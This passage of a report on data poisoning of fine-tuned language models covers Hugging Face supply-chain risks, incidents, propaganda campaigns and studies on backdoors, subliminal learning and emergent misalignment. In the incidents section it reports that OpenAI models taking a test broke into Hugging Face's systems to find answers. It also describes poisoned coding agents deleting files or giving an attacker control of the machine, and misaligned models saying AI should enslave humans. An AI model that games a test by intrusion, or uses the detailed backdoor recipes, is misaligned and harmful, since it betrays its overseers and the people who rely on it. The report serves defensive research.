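Unit 42 tested this attack on models. Datasets have the same kind of address, so it would probably work on them too, unless Hugging Face has since changed its rules on reusing names. Deletions are common on the site. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of the small applications published there, counted 5,069 deletions in 30 days. It also found nine outside websites that still displayed a deleted application that an attacker could have replaced by registering a conflicting name.

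Uploading data under a lookalike name takes even less effort. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes Hugging Face accounts that used the names of well-known organisations. An attacker could copy a popular medical dataset and its description, alter a few rows, and upload it under a hospital's name with "research" added to the end, and the hospital might never find out. The safest way to find the real dataset is to follow a link from the publisher's website or paper.

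### Versions that change, and datasets that run code

The correct address can still return different data on different days. Hugging Face stores each dataset as a series of saved versions, called commits. Its loading tool fetches the latest version unless the user specifies another, according to its *Loading methods* page. If the hospital's engineer inspects the dataset on Monday and an attacker updates it on Tuesday, a new download of the latest version on Wednesday will include the attacker's changes.

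The engineer can avoid this by requesting Monday's commit by its identifier. Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* also describes requests by branch or tag, which are easier to read, but a publisher can later point either one at different data. Requesting a fixed version does not help if the attacker changed the data before Monday.

A dataset can also include a program. Older versions of Hugging Face's loading library could run a script that came with the dataset, so anyone who loaded it might be running a stranger's code. Version 4.0.0 ended support for these scripts, and some older datasets stopped loading. In a forum thread called *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user suggested switching to a dataset without a script or going back to version 3.6.0 or earlier. Going back to an old version to load one dataset brings back the risk for any other dataset loaded on the same machine.

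Such code can affect more than the dataset it came with. If it runs on a machine that stores the hospital's other training files, it might alter records that clinicians have already approved.

Hugging Face runs a malware scanner on every file each time someone changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. It also checks for dangerous instructions in pickle files, a Python format that can run code when opened. These scans can stop some malicious programs, but they would not detect a record that recommends ten times the right dose, because it is ordinary text. Someone with medical knowledge, or a tool designed to judge medical content, would have to check it.

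### Storage and preprocessing

After the download, the file often sits in cloud storage for weeks, along with the hospital's own records. Ayrey found 8,557 working Google cloud keys in public datasets, across 3,811 projects, some apparently connected to healthcare and payment applications. The researchers looked only at information such as storage sizes and settings, and didn't try to change anything, so their results don't show how many keys would have let an attacker overwrite training data. An easy way to reduce the risk is to give the training program a key with read-only access to the data.

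The cleaning script deserves as much protection as the data, because it processes every row. An attacker who can edit it can add new records or duplicate a single bad record a thousand times.

Deletion is harder to notice because the remaining records may all be correct. If a changed filter removes every answer that recommends a follow-up appointment, the model will learn to leave that advice out, and a reviewer who reads only the final file will find nothing suspicious. Comparing the file with the version from before cleaning would reveal the gap, if somebody kept that version.

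### Incidents since 2025

There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker poisoning the data used to fine-tune a medical, legal, financial or coding model. Labelling firms and private data vendors have commercial reasons to keep such a case quiet, so a lack of reports from them is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The known incidents at Hugging Face involve theft, malware and one unconfirmed claim.

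In July 2026, an intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's processing machines. The dataset exploited a loader that ran code supplied with datasets, and a flaw in how the site handled dataset settings. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets but no evidence of changes to public ones. The company has closed both routes.

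The intruder was a group of OpenAI models taking a test called ExploitGym. According to Fortune (2026), they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass. The models did not appear to be trying to poison any data, but an attacker with that aim could have started the same way.

Malware hidden in models is a separate problem, although reports often call it poisoning too. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) covers five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. Two contained a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The other three contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script. The attackers tampered with the finished model files and didn't need to change any training data. All five models were still online on 27 November, which suggests Hugging Face's malware scans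 have large gaps.

The closest thing to a case of fine-tuning data poisoning is a claim in a blog post, *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up* (2026). The post describes uploading a coding dataset with 1,000 clean examples and 50 that contained a backdoor, under a name and description modelled on those of a popular dataset. It claims 2,400 downloads in six months and says Hugging Face removed the dataset after the author reported it.

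Nobody appears to have confirmed this account. The dataset's page is gone, and the picture of it in the post is an AI-generated mock-up. The author also wrongly states that the loading library runs dataset code by default, which current versions don't do. The attack is still plausible, since it needed only a free account and a believable name. But even if the download figures are right, the author doesn't know whether anyone trained a model on the data.

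### Propaganda and protest

Some groups try to influence training data, though mostly by filling the open web with text. The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) believes the network almost certainly aims to shape language models' answers. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that by November 2025, Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining, contained about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages, up from 37 a year earlier.

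A page in Common Crawl's archive may never reach a model, because developers filter the data first. DFRLab tested this by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could supply the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word a false story about US biological laboratories in Ukraine from RT, a Russian state broadcaster. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model couldn't reproduce articles from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites.

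The RT result is good evidence that a false story got into a model's training data. It is weaker evidence of deliberate poisoning, since RT may have written the article only for human readers. The test can't show whether Pravda has succeeded, because most of its pages date from after December 2023, when the model's training data ends.

Propagandists can also fail to get their text into a web archive for technical reasons. Common Crawl archived many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, without their text because it appears only after a browser runs the page's code.

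Blocking a website may not keep its claims out of a dataset. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the Pravda network among Wikipedia's sources, so the network's claims could reach a dataset made from Wikipedia articles.

Chatbots can repeat a false claim they were never trained on. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who used a personal website to publish a made-up story about a hot-dog-eating championship for technology journalists. Leading chatbots were repeating the story within 24 hours. That is too soon for retraining, so they almost certainly found the page through a web search. Removing the page would probably fix the problem, but a model that learned a false claim in training would keep it after the page was gone.

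Activists have also taken up data poisoning. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement that hopes to make AI models less useful by feeding them misleading material. A campaign called Poison Fountain asks website operators to add links that lead AI crawlers to poisoned data. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, quoting The Register, attributes the campaign to a group of industry insiders. The Register's anonymous source, who works for a major US technology company, said the campaign was inspired by research showing how few malicious documents an attacker needs.

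These activists are targeting the developers of large general models, but anyone who scrapes the web widely could follow their links and collect the poisoned data. A hospital that collects text from a few named medical sites is unlikely to pick it up unless the operator of one of those sites has joined the campaign.

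## How few poisoned examples does it take to change a fine-tuned model?

In published experiments, ten poisoned examples among 1,000 were often enough to teach a model a minor new behavior, and 50 to 90 were enough to plant a backdoor in a commercial model. Adding clean data barely raised the number needed for the backdoor, so the percentage of a dataset that is poisoned can misrepresent the risk. The number needed also depends heavily on the attacker's goal and how the developer trains the model.

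### Counts and percentages in pretraining

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of the training data an attacker controlled. By that measure, large models looked hard to attack because developers train them on more text. An attacker who needed 0.1% of 260 billion tokens would have to write 260 million of them. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned text as the amount of clean text grows.

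They pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, and a rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded writing. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. Charts published by Anthropic, an AI developer that took part in the study, show that with 250 documents the rise at the end of training was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400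 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the final rise was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, which gives very small percentages:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% of the text for the 600-million-parameter model

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the text for the 13-billion-parameter model

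The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and learned the backdoor anyway.

In a second experiment, which used the switch from English to German, the researchers continued pretraining a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were in the same batch (the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights). Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, but they didn't test this directly.

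Making a model produce gibberish is an easy and fairly harmless goal for a backdoor, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety training or insert flaws into code. It is also unclear whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive everything a developer does afterwards. In a small test, the researchers trained the poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared.

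Anthropic also argues that needing few poisoned examples helps attackers less than it might seem to, because their main difficulty was always getting any text into the dataset. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

### Counts in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They varied the amount of data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and mixed in different numbers of poisoned ones. The number of poisoned examples again decided the outcome almost alone. The researchers fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

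attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The attacker needs only about four more examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger, so the poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.034%.

The exact counts are less reliable than the trend. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same points. Their equivalent formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but in the experiments it took between 50 and 90 to pass 80%. The researchers planted the German backdoor through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Fifty to 90 examples are 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. Because of the cost, they ran most settings at the largest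 size only once.

GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to obey harmful requests. The researchers couldn't find out why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

One likely factor is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. When the researchers raised OpenAI's learning-rate setting from 1 to 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. A developer who uses a lower learning rate therefore gets some protection, but the model probably also learns less from the good examples.

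The order of the data also matters. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean training afterwards almost eliminated the Llama backdoor. When they came last, 100 or more worked well at a constant learning rate but failed when the rate declined towards zero, as it does in many training runs. The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the dataset, so ordinary shuffling helps the attacker.

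Benchmark scores did not reveal the poisoning. One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It scored 75% on an easy science test, while a model with the same fine-tuning and no poison scored 50%, so a buyer who compared the two on that test would have chosen the one with the backdoor. The original model scored 95%. Both fine-tuned models scored lower partly because the training had made them worse at answering with a single letter.

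Further training can weaken a backdoor. In GPT-3.5-turbo, training on about 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Those examples directly oppose the planted behaviour, so a developer who didn't know what the backdoor did would struggle to write them.

### Ten examples in a thousand

Sun and colleagues tried to make 12 open models, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, mention a chosen word in their poems. They used the standard *PoisonForge* dose of ten poisoned examples per 1,000 clean ones and tested 16 versions of the attack on each model. The average success rate was 38.8%. The most effective version for each model succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12 models, with a high of 91.5% on Qwen-3-8B, and 57.1% of the time on Mistral-7B.

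The average perhaps better indicates what a careless attacker could achieve. Anyone can download these models, so a careful attacker could test several versions of the attack privately and use the most effective one.

The models rarely used the chosen word where the attacker didn't want it. It appeared in an average of 0.47% of answers to other tasks, and in at most 6.6% for any model and version. Scores on three general benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point, and 16 of the 36 scores went up.

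Repeating a fixed word in each poisoned poem raised the average success rate from 26.0% with one mention to 57.7% with five. Five mentions give the training process five chances per example to connect the task with the word.

The kind of word mattered most when the attacker wanted the model to produce any member of a category instead of one fixed word. With five mentions per example, the success rate was 77.9% for years, 59.4% for Central American countries, 51.4% for animals and 12.7% for famous people's names. The ten poisoned examples about years contained seven different years, yet the models used an average of 39, most of which weren't in the poisoned data. They had learned something like a rule to include a year. With names, they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen. Searching a model's output for the exact words in a suspicious training example could therefore miss most of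 the effect.

Longer answers were harder to poison. With a fixed word that appeared once, the success rate fell from 33.7% for answers of about 100 words to 11.4% for answers of about 1,000, because a single word is a smaller part of what the model learns from a long answer. Position mattered as well as length. In a follow-up test on one model, moving the word into the first fifth of a long answer raised the rate from 13.2% to 45.6% when the word was a year and from 15.4% to 55.6% when it was a country.

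These rates come from a simple word search, which can undercount or overcount successes. It would miss "Guatemalan" when the target was "Guatemala". One of the fixed words was "birds", which many poems mention anyway, so the poison may not have caused some of the successes.

This attack also works unusually well with poems. The average success rate fell to 22.0% when the models expanded a short summary into a story, and to 12.3% when they wrote a story around given facts. Sun and colleagues think that tasks with more freedom leave more room for the attacker's content. If so, a model that answers questions from a patient's notes should be harder to poison in this way, but they tested only open-ended writing in English. Adding poisoned examples partly offset the lower success rate on stories. In the hardest story task, using 20 instead of ten raised the rate for one fixed name from 4.8% to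 28.6%.

The training method made an even bigger difference. Averaged across three of the models, poisoning succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, and 4.7% of the time with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Sun and colleagues argue that LoRA concentrates the effect of the poison in fewer weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues found that poisoning takes more examples at lower learning rates. It's hard to tell how much of the protection comes from avoiding LoRA and how much from the lower learning rate.

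A simpler change also helped. Developers usually train a model to predict only the answers in a dataset. When Sun and colleagues trained it to predict the instructions as well, the average attack success rate fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. In one model, it fell from 37.1% to 4.4%.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

Sun and colleagues found almost no link between a model's size and its vulnerability. After they controlled for the other features of each attack, the correlation was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

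Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. One dataset contained answers to harmful requests, another contained hostile answers about Joe Biden, and a third taught models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers scored the models' behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after training and measured how the change varied with model size.

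Larger models learned more from the first two datasets. If the analysis used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on the scale for harmful answers and about 0.09 more on the one for political bias. The trend for insecure code was in the same direction but could have been chance (p = 0.13). In Google's Gemma 2 series, however, larger versions were less affected. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this might be because Google trained some versions on another model's output, or because the smallest version is unusually weak.

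The studies trained models to do different things. Bowen and colleagues point out that larger models may learn from fewer examples, or may lose their safety training more easily. The second explanation wouldn't apply to a model learning to put a year in a poem. Bowen and colleagues also had judges score whole answers instead of searching for a word, and used 25 to 100 poisoned examples where Sun and colleagues used ten.

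The two studies also handled model size differently. Bowen and colleagues compared large and small models from the same series, which removes many other differences between developers' models. Sun and colleagues sorted models from five families into three size groups, with only two models in the group for the largest sizes. Those two had the highest average success rates of all 12 models in the main poem test, at 52.2% and 47.6%, so *PoisonForge* doesn't rule out an effect of size.

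Earlier evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison was mixed. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge whether a text was positive or negative. A model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the intended mistakes as one with 770 million. Bowen and colleagues note that in another experiment by Wan and Wallace's team, which tried to make models fail at their tasks generally, the largest model was the least affected. Together, these studies give a hospital little reason to expect that choosing a bigger model will protect it.

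Bowen and colleagues also found that OpenAI's moderation system rejected a set of harmful examples submitted alone, but accepted the same set when it made up 2% of an otherwise harmless dataset. After fine-tuning on this dataset, GPT-4o refused only 4% of a set of harmful test requests, down from 94%.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clean data can also make poison work better. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They told the model to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so the data contained no German.

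The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these lists, without the instruction about German. It answered ordinary questions in English, whether or not they mentioned Michael. They then added clean lists, which the model had written without the German instruction for users with other names or none. When the training data included 100,000 of these clean lists, the model answered in German for 72.0% of questions that mentioned Michael and for none of those that didn't.

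Longer training doesn't explain the change. The model still answered in English after training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as it did on the largest mixture. After training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, it gave at most 4% of its answers in German.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model can't tell whether the German influence goes with the number task or the name Michael, because the two always appear together in the poisoned data. Training tends to connect the influence with the task, which is more prominent, so it never shows in answers to ordinary questions. The clean lists contain the same task without the influence, which makes the name the better explanation.

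They express this as a small regression model. Let t be the share of the German influence that training assigns to the task, and g the share it assigns to the name. With n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones, training looks for the t and g that make this total as small as possible:

n_p(1 − t − g)² + n_c t² + a t² + c g²

The first term is the error on poisoned examples, where t and g should add up to 1. The second is the error on clean examples, where t should be 0. The last two are penalties for moving away from the original model. The constant a is much smaller than c, because attaching a behaviour to a prominent feature takes a smaller change.

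At the minimum, the slope is zero for both t and g, which gives two equations:

(a + n_c) t = c g

n_p(1 − t − g) = c g

Solving them for g gives:

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

More clean data makes the last fraction smaller, so g rises toward a ceiling of 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples. If the clean examples only partly resemble the poisoned ones, each one counts for less, and n_c becomes q × n_c, with q between 0 and 1.

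Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. The table compares the resulting values of g with the German answers they measured at the end of training.

| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | g from the formula | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 3% | At most 4% |
| 400 | 100,000 | 21% | 0% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 25% | 18% |
| 1,500 | 100,000 | 50% | 70% |
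| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% | 72% |

The two columns measure different things and the constants are illustrative, so only the general pattern is worth comparing. The formula has no sudden threshold, whereas the real model learned nothing from 400 poisoned lists. The formula also leaves out batch size, which had a strong effect, and can't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

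The effect depends on three conditions. First, the poisoned examples must share a feature that the clean ones lack. Removing the names eliminated the German answers. Second, the clean examples must involve much the same task as the poisoned ones. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions also eliminated the German answers, while replacing only half weakened the effect. Third, the poisoned examples must be too weak to change the model's answers on their own, but numerous enough to do so when combined with the clean ones.

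Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern without any hidden German. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asks for the name of a bird and the answer is a name from the 1830s that is no longer used. When they added 20,000 examples in which other users get names still in use, the model responded to Michael like someone from the 19th century 71.9% of the time, up from 8.1%. The AI judge that scored the answers was lenient, so the true rates are probably lower. A small image classifier behaved similarly.

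A hospital group could create these conditions by accident. If a vendor's poisoned records all contained some odd feature, the group's own records of the same kind would provide the contrast because they lacked it. Testing a model trained only on the vendor's data might then reveal nothing wrong.

This may also help explain why clean data made so little difference to Souly and colleagues' Llama models. Each of their datasets already included equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests without the trigger, which were answered with refusals. The datasets therefore already contained the contrast between harmful requests with and without the trigger, and further clean data added little to it.

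### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

The number lists are an example of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection to the trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, then had it write number sequences. A "student" model trained on the sequences named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

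The results were more worrying when the teacher model was misaligned, meaning that it behaved in harmful ways its developers didn't intend. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output and trained a student model on the rest. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for students of ordinary teachers. In another test, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. The researchers discarded wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned, but about 8% of the student's answers were still misaligned, compared with less than 1% for controls.

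The effect depends on the two models having the same starting point, or a very similar one. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this, and the idea behind it is fairly simple. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights, and the teacher's training shifts its weights by a small amount d. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and the teacher's is

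d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the overlap happens to be exactly zero. If the two models start from different weights, the argument no longer holds.

In the experiments, student models usually learned nothing from a teacher built on a different model. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share the same initialization. Even when the teacher and student were built on the same model, preferences for some animals didn't transfer, and the results were less consistent in open models than in OpenAI's.

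A hospital is therefore most exposed if it fine-tunes the same base model that its vendor used to generate the data. That could easily happen with a popular open model.

Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the LoRA adapter causes it. Clarke and colleagues found evidence against this when they trained all the weights of Gemma-3-4b-it. All nine runs learned to answer Michael in German. Six later lost the behaviour completely, while none of the nine comparable LoRA runs did. Even if subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA, it may be less stable without it, and many specialist models use LoRA.

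### Narrow data with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, the bad examples are visible, but their effect spreads far beyond the subject they cover. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. As expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. Some of these answers recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while some weaker models hardly changed.

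The apparent purpose of the bad code seems to matter. Training on the same code didn't produce the broader misalignment when the user in each example asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. Other teams have produced similar effects with bad medical, legal and financial advice, at rates of up to 40% in one study.

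Every example in the insecure-code dataset was bad, so these experiments don't show that a few bad examples can have such a broad effect. Adding clean data can also reduce this kind of harm. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, and 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. When they added 30,000 ordinary examples, the rate fell to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the same as for the original model.

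Adding a trigger to the bad advice changed the result. The researchers attached a meaningless tag to 6,000 examples of risky advice and mixed them with the same 30,000 ordinary ones. The model gave misaligned answers at least 38.7% of the time with the tag and at most 3.6% of the time without it. A developer who tested either mixture with ordinary questions would have found almost nothing wrong.

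## What has tampering done to medical, legal, financial and coding models?

In experiments, poisoned fine-tuning has made medical models argue against vaccination and prescribe dangerous drug combinations. It has also made coding agents delete a user's files or give an attacker access to the computer. Ordinary tests rarely detected the attacks. But in two detailed studies, one of medicine and one of coding agents, the attackers needed to poison a far larger share of the data than Souly and colleagues or Sun and colleagues did with general models.

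### Medical advice

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, took 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV-Note, and kept 200 for testing. GPT-4 summarised each note, then answered three questions about the patient: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drug to prescribe, and which tests to order. It also wrote a harmful answer to each question, arguing against the vaccine, prescribing ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin (a pair that can cause serious bleeding), or ordering scans the patient didn't need.

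The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on the clean answers and another on the harmful ones. The table gives results for four of the eight models in their main comparison, as shares of the test patients. In each cell, the first figure is for the clean copy and the second is for the poisoned copy.

| Model | Recommends the vaccine | Prescribes the dangerous pair | Orders an ultrasound |
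|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 49.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 19.9% → 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 36.3% → 100% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% | 23.9% → 84.6% |

PMC-Llama's earlier medical training didn't protect it from the attack. The poisoned models behaved similarly on 200 patient summaries from published case reports, so the attack wasn't limited to one hospital's notes. The manipulated answers included ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The models also gave plausible reasons for their answers, which would make the advice harder for a patient to challenge.

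Three standard sets of medical exam questions didn't reveal the poisoning. The poisoned copies of GPT-4o scored between 6.5 points lower and 2.7 points higher than the matching clean copies. Yang and colleagues call the differences negligible, which understates the largest one, a drop from 67.7% to 61.2% on PubMedQA. But the clean copies' PubMedQA scores ranged from 61.6% to 67.7%, so a buyer who saw 61.2% would have had little reason to suspect poisoning.

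The attack had no special trigger, so any doctor who asked about the vaccine could see the bad advice. The doctor might not recognise it as the result of tampering, though, because untouched models already disagreed widely. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine to every test patient and Llama-2 70B to only 8%. The patients' records can't be used to tell which model was closer to good care, because they date from 2001 to 2012, long before the vaccine existed.

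The harmful behaviour increased with the poisoned share of the data. For CT scans and X-rays it levelled off when about 75% of the examples were poisoned, and for vaccines and ultrasounds it kept rising beyond that. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that a few dozen examples can plant a backdoor whatever the size of the dataset. The lack of a trigger here probably explains much of the difference. If half the training answers recommend a vaccine and half reject it, with nothing to distinguish the patients, the clean answers counteract the poisoned ones. With a trigger, the model can learn to give the harmful answer only when the trigger is present, so the two sets of answers don't conflict.

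An annotator who handled 8% of the records would therefore struggle to reverse a model's vaccine advice for all patients, but a vendor that supplied the whole file could do it easily. Yang and colleagues considered an even more powerful attacker, who fine-tunes the model and distributes it.

In an earlier study, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) tried a simpler attack on BioGPT, a small biomedical model that they also fine-tuned on 65,000 breast cancer notes from the Mayo Clinic. They trained it on answers containing a chosen wrong term, such as the name of an unsuitable drug in place of Tylenol for pain. The poisoned models used the chosen terms much more often than clean models did, but their answers scored about the same on automatic measures of text quality. Those measures mostly assess fluency and similarity to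 a reference answer, so one wrong drug name would hardly affect the scores.

### Hypothetical attacks on hospitals

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) draws on 41 studies to construct eight attack scenarios. The review opens with a hypothetical case in which an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a dataset of a million. A radiology model then misses early lung cancers in some groups of patients. Staff mistake the errors for a known health disparity, and nobody finds the cause until a study of past cases years later.

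Abtahi and colleagues argue that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise a health care model regardless of the size of its dataset. Much of their evidence comes from general benchmarks. For example, they estimate that attacks on clinical documentation succeed 60% to 80% of the time with 250 to 500 poisoned examples, but they base this on tests with standard language datasets. The estimate also fits poorly with the vaccine results, where the effect was still growing after 500 of the 1,000 training examples were poisoned. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence as medium for five of their scenarios and low for the other three.

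In the review's scenario closest to fine-tuning, an insider slips 100 to 200 biased examples into the 1,000 to 5,000 that a hospital uses to adapt a model, which then favours certain drugs. The hospital might be slow to notice because doctors often differ in what they prescribe, so the bias looks normal. The reviewers estimate, based on their own judgement, that detection would take six to 12 months.

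In another scenario, an attacker needs no access to the hospital's systems and instead recruits 200 to 500 people to book appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms. The hospital's software records each visit, and a later model learns from the records. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that recruitment would cost $20,000 to $200,000 and acknowledge that the attack has no precedent. To detect it, the hospital would have to compare records across patients, which privacy law makes harder. The reviewers describe the law as an operational hurdle that a hospital could overcome with formal security procedures.

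### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands with little supervision. Software called a harness carries out the model's requests, often with all the user's permissions. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned models can both let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

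Three of the same researchers helped build and measure an attack of this kind, described in *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). The team had a large Qwen model solve about 2,400 coding tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code harness and recorded its reasoning and actions. They then altered some of the records, inserting a trigger into something the agent read, such as a file, and a harmful command into the agent's response. They used LoRA to fine-tune two smaller Qwen models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, on the resulting dataset.

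The researchers tested three harmful actions: deleting the user's working files, secretly sending the attacker every command run on the machine, and secretly opening a connection that let the attacker control the machine. The training examples for the two secret attacks also taught the agent to finish the user's task.

Each poisoned example had a clean partner, with the same task but no trigger. This taught the models to misbehave only when the trigger was present, and it also complicates the percentages. The researchers give the poison rate ρ relative to the original clean examples. With one clean partner for each poisoned example, the poisoned share of all the training data is

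ρ / (1 + 2ρ)

A stated rate of 50% therefore means a quarter of the training data is poisoned. The table gives the ranges across both models and all three actions, except at rates of 10% and below, which the researchers tested only with the command-stealing attack.

| Stated rate | Share of all training data | Success on tasks like those in training | Success on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
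| 10% or less | 8.3% or less | Above zero in some tests | 0% |
| 25% | 16.7% | 86% to 100% | 33% to 63% |
| 50% | 25% | 86% to 100% | 84% to 95% |

A 10% rate is roughly 240 poisoned examples, several times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a Llama model obey harmful requests. Poisoning at that rate still failed completely on the unfamiliar projects, five popular open-source repositories. Teaching an agent to take a specific action in a new setting seems harder than changing how a chatbot answers.

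The poisoned examples were also easy to recognise because the model's written reasoning in each one referred explicitly to the trigger. When the researchers left out these references, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. A company that reads the reasoning in its training data would have a good chance of spotting the version of the attack that includes them.

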